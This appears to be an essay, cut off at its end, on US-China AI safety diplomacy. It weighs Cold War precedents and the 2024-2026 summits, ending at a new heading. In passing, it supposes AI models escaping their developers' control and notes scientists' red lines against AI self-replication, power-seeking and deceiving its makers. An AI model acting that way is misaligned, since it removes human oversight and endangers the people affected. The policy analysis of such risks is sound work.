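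The evidence that scientists influenced leaders is weaker. Soviet participants had access to the top leadership, but hardly any record survives of what they told those leaders. A 1972 Soviet document by Millionshchikov does credit Pugwash proposals with several treaties, including the ABM Treaty, but he wrote it to justify continued government support, according to a note in ISSF, a forum for historians of international security.

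Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defence from American officials. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Moscow changed course over the next few years, possibly for a simpler reason. If Soviet advisers had decided that missile defence would not work, Moscow gave up very little by signing the treaty, and Brezhnev got an agreement he wanted. Rani thinks it about as likely that the leaders would have signed for this reason as that the scientists' concerns were crucial.

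Even the leading example of Track 2 diplomacy has only a roughly even chance of having made the difference. The treaty's direct effect was also modest, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani still counts the case as a possible big win, and argues that a few big wins may account for most of the value of such dialogues. Because the dialogues are cheap, that is a reasonable argument for funding them, but it gives little reason to expect any particular one to succeed.

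The conditions behind the Soviet case are fairly demanding. The scientists met often enough to trust each other, they had access to the leadership, and the leaders already had their own reasons to want an agreement. Even a good dialogue with Chinese AI researchers would lack that access if no senior official consulted them.

### Weapon locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts how the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by mistake, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI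 Security* (2025) treats the episode as a precedent and suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself.

The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons. It is hard to say how much this owed to the American idea. The Communist Party had long worried about its control over the armed forces and had for years stored warheads apart from the missiles, so it might well have adopted locks anyway. But the United States gave up almost nothing by making the gesture, so it was worth making even without a high chance of success.

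A gesture of this kind carries little risk only if the safety method can be separated from the weapon. Later locks were built deeper into the warhead. When China asked for help with them in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American designs.

### Rules for ships

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were shouldering each other, and aircraft were making mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at an American aircraft carrier. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, and the two navies signed an agreement in May 1972.

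The Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. It also set up an annual review where each navy could complain about the other. Within two years, incidents had fallen from 100 to 40 a year, according to an earlier article cited in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012). In 1973, the two navies had nearly 150 warships in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, without a serious clash between them.

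Relations in general were improving at the time, so the drop in incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. The years when relations got worse provide better evidence. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Pentagon officials considered postponing the next review. A legal adviser pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May 1980. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Americans turned down the usual lavish entertainment, and that their hosts kept pointing out that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

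John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Of the Cold War cases, this one has the strongest evidence that contact itself made a difference, because a particular complaint came just before a particular change, even as the wider relationship was getting worse.

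The United States has since signed very similar arrangements with China, with much worse results. The two defence ministries agreed on maritime consultations in 1998 and on rules of behaviour in 2014, borrowing from the Soviet agreement, but dangerous encounters continued. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, gave several reasons. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail freely, whereas China wants foreign forces out of waters near its coast. The reviews with the Soviets were secret, so a Soviet admiral could admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him, but today each side publishes video of the other's conduct. The Chinese arrangements also bind only the defence ministry, and Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contacts to show displeasure, usually over Taiwan.

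Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, opposed a Chinese version in 2012, partly because most of the harassment came from civilian ships that the rules would not cover. In 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop.

Conflicting interests are the most convincing explanation, because they also account for the worst lapse under the Soviet agreement. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. Rules against accidents worked when both sides regarded a collision as an accident. An American admiral has said he believes Chinese crews are under orders to be more aggressive, and if he is right, better signalling can't do much to stop them. AI poses both kinds of danger. Anyone would regard a model's escape from its developers' control as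 an accident, but a government that uses AI to break into a rival's networks acts deliberately.

### Inside the weapons laboratories

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues say the experiment helped advance arms control agreements. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two countries' weapons laboratories began working together directly. Russia had huge stocks of bomb material, poor fences and scientists who sometimes went unpaid. The United States provided money and advice for locks, sensors and accounting systems at Russian sites. By 2000, the two sides trusted each other enough to discuss how to take warheads apart safely. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes the workshop where their specialists did so, in a Russian weapons city.

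The evidence that contact changed something is strong in this case, because Americans helped install the equipment, although nobody can count the thefts it prevented. But the comparison with China is weak, because Russia in the 1990s was nearly bankrupt and wanted the help. Russia ended most of the work in 2014, after it had recovered and become hostile again.

China's contacts with American nuclear scientists began in November 1972, when the director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center received a visitor from Beijing's Institute of Atomic Energy. Such contacts have benefited both countries, according to a 2026 history published by AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the programme between the weapons laboratories to a State Department request in July 1994. Its scientists worked on how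 to guard and account for nuclear material and how to verify arms control treaties.

The US-China arms control exchange lasted only a few years. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon designs and using laboratory visits to gather intelligence. The government cancelled the exchange. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a rebuttal from the Livermore weapons laboratory, said that elaborate controls had been in place from the start and that the benefits were only beginning. Livermore was defending its own conduct, but by saying the benefits were only beginning, it also conceded that there was little yet to show.

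Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, has watched China rise from a nuclear backwater to a near-peer of the United States in nuclear weapons. A former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Hecker disputes the common American view that it got there mainly by theft. He took part in the exchanges, so he has a stake in the answer as well. The dates support him on one point. The most serious loss that the Cox committee alleged involved the design of an American warhead, and the main evidence was a Chinese document dated 1988, years before the programme began. (Chinese weapons scientists had also visited American laboratories during the 1980s, so the dates clear this programme and not every contact.)

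Scientific contact between rivals can fail because of Washington as well as Beijing. The U.S.-China nuclear laboratory exchanges ended without anyone having to prove that they leaked secrets. The espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, largely collapsed in 2000, yet in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchanges to resume, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

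### How contact changed Chinese officials

Alastair Iain Johnston, who later defended engagement's record, had studied how such contact affects the people involved. His 2008 book *Social States* follows Chinese diplomats and arms control specialists from 1980 to 2000 and distinguishes three ways an institution can influence its members. Newcomers may copy what others do to get by, go along with the group to win approval or avoid disgrace, or be persuaded and come to want something different.

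The test ban is Johnston's main example of the desire for approval. When talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1994, China wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions and objected to using spy satellites and similar means to check compliance. Medeiros (2001) describes the Chinese and American positions as seemingly irreconcilable. China still signed in 1996, although it had carried out 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and a ban would therefore hold back its weapon designers more. Johnston argues that no reward or threat was large enough to explain why China signed, and that it did so largely to avoid looking like the country that had blocked a popular treaty.

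He found the clearest signs of persuasion in a regional security forum in Southeast Asia. Chinese officials were suspicious of it at first, but some came to defend that kind of diplomacy in discussions at home.

It is good evidence that contact can change officials, but there are rival explanations. China finished its last series of tests weeks before signing the ban, so it gave up less than it appeared to. Diplomats who build careers on international meetings also have a personal reason to praise them. Above all, these specialists did not command the army or run the Party. China's rapid nuclear build-up since 2020 suggests that their views, even if sincere, did not prevail when the leadership wanted something else.

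For AI, it matters which of the three processes is at work. Two officials may give identical speeches in support of safety rules, but one who wants to protect China's image will care less once the audience loses interest, while one who has come to fear losing control of an AI system has a reason to keep supporting the rules.

### Why AI rules might hold where tariffs failed

Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, clearly states the hopeful case in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. He starts with the failure of American tariffs and export controls. Following the political scientist William Norris, he argues that economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the sender does, can't buy the same thing elsewhere, and can accept the sender's demands.

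Andrade thinks American policy toward China met none of these conditions. China could retaliate, for instance with its own controls on rare earths. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept growing as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. Washington was also in effect asking Beijing to accept technological inferiority indefinitely.

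He argues that AI is different because it involves far fewer organizations. Tariffs had to reach some 50,000 exporters, while the frontier chips and models are held by perhaps two dozen organizations in the two countries, whose chief executives governments can summon. The two countries also share a danger, since neither benefits if an AI system causes a catastrophe in the other. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

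He would add to this a channel for reporting incidents and common methods of measuring dangerous capabilities. Developers would test new models against three limits before release: no AI should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. He warns that the opportunity will shrink as commercial networks grow.

The contrast with tariffs is fair but limited, because tariffs were meant to force China to change, while trade engagement was meant to make change attractive. The two failed for different reasons, so a rule that avoids the failure of tariffs may still fail the way engagement did.

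### Testing the argument

Andrade hopes AI will follow the path of civil aviation, where engineers agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on what to do about it. He writes that no firm can ship its way around a technical specification, but a firm can ignore one. Aviation rules work because countries can refuse to let uncertified aircraft land. An AI model arrives as a file or over the Internet, and a measuring standard alone doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model that scores badly.

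Open-weight models make this worse. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model, and users with modest skills can strip out many of its safeguards. Andrade acknowledges the problem and treats it as a reason to hurry. It is also a reason to doubt his central claim, because one release can undo everyone else's restraint, and several of the Chinese companies he lists, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights of their strong models.

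A simple calculation shows why the number of developers then matters so much. Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping to a rule, independently of the rest, and a single breach defeats it. With *n* developers, the chance that the rule holds is 0.95 to the power *n*:

- For the nine companies Andrade names, it is 63 percent.
- For two dozen, it is 29 percent.
- For 100, it is less than 1 percent.

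Developers influence one another, so their choices aren't fully independent, and many rules can still work after a breach or two. Still, two dozen developers is a number between two navies and 50,000 exporters. The number of developers able to reach any given level of capability also keeps rising, because others can later build, at lower cost, what only the leaders can build this year.

China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Most were far less advanced than frontier systems, and some were built on other companies' models. The figure partly supports Andrade's argument, since it shows that Beijing already has an approval process that public AI services must pass. Beijing designed that process largely to control political content, but it could add safety tests.

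American developers are harder to direct than he suggests. He describes the leading laboratories as closely tied to the state, but also reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about its military use. The United States could bind its developers by law, but an agreement with Beijing would not bind them by itself.

Restraint on AI also conflicts with commercial incentives, whereas nobody had a commercial reason to let Soviet and American warships collide. A company that spent heavily on training a model earns nothing from it while it waits for approval, and Chinese developers are already selling access in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. One of the main objections to nuclear comparisons in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is that companies profit from spreading their models, and copying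 software needs no scarce material like uranium.

The United States and China seem to recognize many of the same dangers from AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But many of the American passages came from Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The two countries may also mean different things by the same words. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, warns that "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners.

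Two sides may fail to cooperate even when they understand a danger in the same way, because each would like the other to slow down while it carries on. The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this problem because neither navy gained much from dangerous sailing. Reporting AI accidents may avoid it too. Limits on training more capable models would not, and for those limits this problem matters more than the number of laboratories.

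The ozone layer offers a good parallel for a danger created by private companies, which nuclear history does not. A small number of firms made most of the chemicals that were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase those chemicals out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and substitutes were becoming available. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. An agreement can work when there are few producers and a shared danger, with help from substitutes, penalties and a way to detect cheating, but AI so far has little of that help.

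### How the choice of cases moves the odds

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a rough estimate of the chance of success from past cases. The estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of past successes and *n* is the number of cases. Without the added terms, two failures in two cases would put the chance of success at zero. In the table, success means that a policy achieved its main purpose, which is a deliberately crude measure.

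| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade meant to change a great power | China and Russia since the 1990s | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Technical contact between nuclear rivals, judged by outcome | Pugwash, weapon locks, Incidents at Sea, US–Russian laboratories, US–Chinese laboratories | 4 of 5 | 71% |
| The same five, counting only strong evidence that contact was the cause | As above | 2 of 5 | 43% |
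| US–Chinese security arrangements | Laboratory exchange, 1998 maritime talks, military hotline, 2014 rules of behaviour, 2015 cyber pledge | 0 of 5 | 14% |

The estimate ranges from 14 to 71 percent before AI is considered. The last row draws partly on Kimmel, who recalls that the Chinese military did not answer the American defence secretary's hotline call during the 2023 balloon crisis, and that a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets online was short-lived. The US–Chinese laboratory exchange is listed in two classes because it fits both.

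None of these classes is a fair sample. Historians write about Pugwash because something important followed it, and a reader of Rani raised this objection. Including hundreds of forgotten meetings would lower the score for technical contact. Selection also hides successes, because a hotline that fails in a crisis makes the news, while a quiet exchange that prevents a misunderstanding goes unrecorded.

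The people who would conduct AI talks also seem to compare them to different things. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and a separate group of experts in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in widely shared software. The AI experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The samples are tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the split is what one would expect if the former officials were remembering negotiations with Beijing and the AI experts were thinking of arms control.

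Using several reference classes reduces the error from picking the wrong one. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 50 percent to US–Chinese arrangements, 40 percent to the strict count of nuclear contact and 10 percent to trade. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 14 + 0.4 × 43 + 0.1 × 25, or about 27 percent. A second forecaster who thinks nuclear contact is the better guide can swap the two larger weights and get about 30 percent. If each had used only the class they weighted most, their estimates would have been 29 points apart. The combined estimate is only a starting point, to be revised as evidence about the talks themselves comes in.

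The weights should also differ by strategy. An incident channel closely resembles the naval agreements and the hotline, and joint research closely resembles the laboratory exchanges. Looser chip controls have no counterpart among the safety programmes, none of which involved selling the Soviet Union missile parts. The nearest détente-era case is a commercial sale. In 1972 the US government allowed a Vermont company to sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, and critics later charged that the machines had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

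## What have US–China talks on AI safety achieved?

The AI talks themselves offer only a little evidence so far. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, official talks produced one sentence about nuclear weapons that both sides agreed to, a standing dialogue, and an agreement to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The most ambitious claimed result is a shared rule about AI in military decisions, but only the American account of it is public.

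### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting. US officials called the discussion candid and constructive, and said they had raised China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

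*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the trouble with the talks to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It is the most definite commitment the talks have produced, but it is narrow, because both armed forces remain free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and targeting, all of which shape what a leader believes when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

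The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022. China had not made that commitment publicly, and in September 2024 it declined to endorse principles on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, backed at a conference in Seoul. So China did change its public position in Lima, but only on a point that it is hard to imagine any leader opposing.

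### Was Geneva a failure?

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, writes that the Geneva dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress". But Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, writes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the dialogue "produced" the agreement on nuclear weapons later that year.

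Both verdicts are possible because Singer and Concordia AI judge the meeting by different standards. Singer judges it by the Americans' goal of starting a detailed conversation about extreme risks from frontier models, which didn't happen. Concordia AI judges it by the agreement that followed, on a subject that diplomats could settle without technical experts.

The order of events doesn't show that the Geneva talks produced the pledge, because the idea was older than the talks. Press reports had predicted a pledge of this kind before the California summit in 2023, and an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make one on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the delegations met. The two governments could also have negotiated the wording elsewhere, such as in the long private meetings between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister.

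A made-up example shows how far apart the two verdicts are. Suppose the leaders had a 50 percent chance of agreeing on the sentence without Geneva and a 60 percent chance with it, and that the meeting could only have helped. Given that they did agree, the chance that Geneva made the difference is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.6, or about 17 percent. On those numbers, Geneva probably did not produce the statement, but the meeting was still worthwhile, because ten extra percentage points is a good result for one day of talks. A record of who first proposed the sentence, and where, would settle most of this, but neither government has published one.

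### Two years without talks

After the Geneva talks, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. No single crisis caused the gap. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and had other business with Beijing, mostly tariffs. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October but did not restart the talks.

By the spring of 2026, both governments had a reason to talk because of what new AI models could do. Singer points out that frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws in software that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning banks to prepare for attacks. In China, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the risks were growing, according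 to a summary by Concordia AI. The essay appeared on the day Trump arrived in Beijing. If alarm at a new model led the two sides to resume talks, past engagement deserves little of the credit.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups, and he ranked the planned talks among the trip's three most important achievements.

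He also said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. They began in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under" the mechanism for economic and trade consultations. In 2024 a White House official and a diplomat led the American team in Geneva, but in 2026 the Treasury Secretary took charge, and the same officials were negotiating tariffs that week. The AI talks are now part of a channel that both governments have good reason to keep open, but negotiators could also easily use AI safety as a bargaining chip.

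### The September texts

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and this time both governments published what they had agreed. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and would set up a channel between them for AI incidents. The AI dialogue is the seventh item in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American version is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages together, and they match almost word for word.

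The obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Neither passage defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel or sets a deadline for replies. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. That standard would exclude most failures in a laboratory unless each government interpreted it broadly.

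The two governments disagree about global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Both governments still accept bilateral talks, which are about the only format they currently agree on.

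According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, and analysts saw its value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but set no date.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the rule from that interview: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

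These are very different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing its target, a ship's automatic defence against missiles and perhaps a program that routes fuel trucks. The last would allow a general to approve an invasion and leave everything after that to machines. "Involved" is also vague, since a person with ten seconds to veto a machine's choice is involved in it. When the Pentagon updated its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, it asked only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American diplomats have long resisted anything stricter. If Bessent meant the broad version, he was announcing a change in American policy as well as Chinese policy, though he gave no sign of doing so.

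The Chinese government's account of the meeting, carried in full in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. According to that account, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and to keep AI under human control at all times. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but a Chinese leader might say the same about a chatbot. Trump's summary was even vaguer. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). This was still a change of tone, since The Straits Times notes that in September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

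Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military rule would work. It is also unclear whether the November exchange promised in September took place as a separate session or whether the leaders' hour together replaced it.

| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only one of them reported |
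|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had discussed the risks of AI | US: it raised Chinese misuse of AI. China: it objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would start a government dialogue on AI | US: the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange in November and a channel for incidents | US: both leaders would say "super intelligence" |
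| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders had discussed the risks of AI | US: humans must take part in military decisions |

The right-hand column has some value, because Bessent was in Shenzhen and would risk embarrassment if Beijing denied his account. But a government's own officials and third countries can hold it to a statement it has published in its own language, and China has published nothing of this kind about military AI since 2024. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could easily put the rule in writing.

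### How talks are supposed to make anyone safer

Supporters of the talks have different ideas of what they can achieve. The most modest is that officials who share definitions of terms such as "loss of control" and "red-teaming" (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) should be less likely to misread each other. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, lists terminology among the subjects she thinks the two countries could usefully discuss. Unofficial groups have been discussing it for years. Her centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington began a private dialogue on AI and security in 2019, and their experts have worked on a common glossary.

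The record of trade casts doubt on the idea that familiarity brings aims closer. Chinese officials became fluent in the language of the WTO, but their aims did not change. The trade record offers no evidence on whether a shared definition would prevent a misunderstanding in an emergency. So far, the two sides seem to use different terms. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence in the same conversation.

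#### Warning each other

The incident channel rests on a more practical theory, that a quick warning keeps an accident from turning into a conflict. Xiao warns that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel can work without China becoming friendlier, as long as each government finds it worthwhile to use.

Whether a government gains by warning the other side about an AI accident depends on the chance that the other side mistakes it for an attack (*p*), the damage if it does (*L*), and the harm to the government from admitting the accident (*c*). If a warning would remove the risk, the government gains by sending one when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a runaway Chinese program is spreading through American power companies, with *p* at 10 percent, *L* at 100 and *c* at 5. The expected damage from silence is 10, so Beijing should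 call Washington. Now suppose a model has tried to escape its developers' control inside a laboratory in Hangzhou, and nobody abroad has noticed. Washington has nothing to misread, so *p* is close to zero and Beijing would lose by calling.

A channel that depends on self-interest will therefore probably carry news of accidents that have already crossed a border, but very little about near misses at home. Unfortunately, safety researchers would most like to hear about the near misses. This selective reporting also makes silence hard to interpret, since there may have been no incidents or neither side may be reporting them.

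The trade record does cast doubt on one assumption of this theory, that Beijing will keep a useful arrangement out of wider disputes. Beijing suspended counternarcotics work in 2022, although it had no interest in more drug smuggling, and it used rare earths as leverage in 2025. The trade record does not show whether officials who receive a warning would believe it. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. An American official who thinks so may suspect that a Chinese report of an accident is meant to cover up a deliberate attack.

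#### Holding back together

Some Chinese experts hope for limits as well as warnings. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, would extend the Lima sentence to the other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, and turn it into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He thinks it unrealistic to ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether, so countries would need to agree on which uses to prohibit. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia may have created an opening for this in Shenzhen, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable.

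The trade record casts doubt on one version of this theory, in which a government restrains itself because the relationship is good. China cut its tariffs under an agreement that offered it something definite in return, but it did not loosen its grip on dissent, for which the agreement offered nothing. However, the United States asked only China to change, so the trade record provides no evidence about limits that would bind both countries equally, the only kind Sun has in mind.

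American reluctance may be the bigger obstacle on frontier models, unlike on nuclear weapons. Bessent defends the Shenzhen understanding by saying it has "nothing to do with competition", and also insists that American laboratories must stay ahead. That defence would not cover a limit on how capable models may become, because such a limit would directly affect competition.

#### Separate work on the same problem

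Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Under this approach, each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, and the two would compare notes where they could. Neither would have to trust the other or check up on it. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, expressed a similar idea before the Beijing summit, when he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety in which both sides check their brakes before setting off.

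Singer proposes that officials start by comparing how they organise red teams, much as car makers everywhere have come to rely on crash tests. They would not share the prompts that draw sensitive information out of a model, or the specialised biological data that could make one more dangerous. He wants the American government to plan the exchange with the companies that build frontier models, because they know best which details would reveal too much, but to keep in mind that those companies have their own interests.

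The trade record casts doubt on the idea that exposure to foreign practice changes how the Party governs. China adopted foreign commercial law but not free speech, and it might well adopt tests for dangerous biology while ignoring tests of how a model could help the police. But the record doesn't undermine the argument that China will act on AI safety out of self-interest. China cleaned up its air because pollution was harming its own people, and it doesn't need American persuasion to worry about a model that nobody controls.

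But the stronger Chinese developers' own interest in testing their models, the less the talks can add. If they would test properly anyway, a dialogue about testing can only make the tests somewhat better or earlier. That could still justify the small expense of holding talks, but it would be a poor reason to make a large concession.

#### From scientists to governments

Another theory relies on talks between people with no official authority. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks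 on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants worked on how to prevent breaches and check for them.

Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so these ideas could reach it through them. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee the safety of AI. The timing is consistent with the talks having had some influence, but as with Pugwash and the missile treaty, the evidence doesn't show whether they influenced the leadership.

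As with Pugwash, it is hard to tell whether Chinese experts persuaded their government or were allowed to say in public what it had already decided to do. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for a revival of official AI talks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The next month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. In May the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue. This sequence fits either explanation, though scholars at state institutions rarely campaign abroad for a policy that the leadership opposes.

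The trade record is evidence against the last step, from changed minds to changed policy. Many educated Chinese people hold fairly liberal views, and the Party still governs as before. But the Party had a firm view about its hold on power, and it may have none about how to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. Specialists usually have more influence over questions their leaders haven't decided, and the trade record contains no evidence about those.

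### What Chinese experts want

The Chinese writers whom Concordia AI surveyed around the May summit do not speak for their government, and they disagree on some points. Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She would limit cooperation to narrow subjects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint drills for an AI emergency. Sun lists more subjects, including terrorists' misuse of AI, its effects on employment and its uses in public health.

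Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out the clearest terms for talks. She writes that any exchange must be reciprocal, and that China would not accept being brought into risk-assessment systems defined by the United States alone. She also warns that safety should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The United States already restricts some of these, and it added overseas cloud services in November 2026. Her warning is therefore partly a complaint about export controls, which the Chinese delegation also made, less politely, in Geneva.

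CICIR's essay argues that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world toward workable rules, while Cai rejects a closed club of a few technological powers and wants poorer countries included. The Chinese foreign ministry has kept both options open by praising the bilateral talks and the United Nations in the same answer.

These experts mostly describe protection against accidents, crime and war, along with equal standing for China. None of them presents the talks as a way to slow down Chinese AI, and no Chinese participant has offered the slowdown that an American might hope for.

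### The sceptics' case

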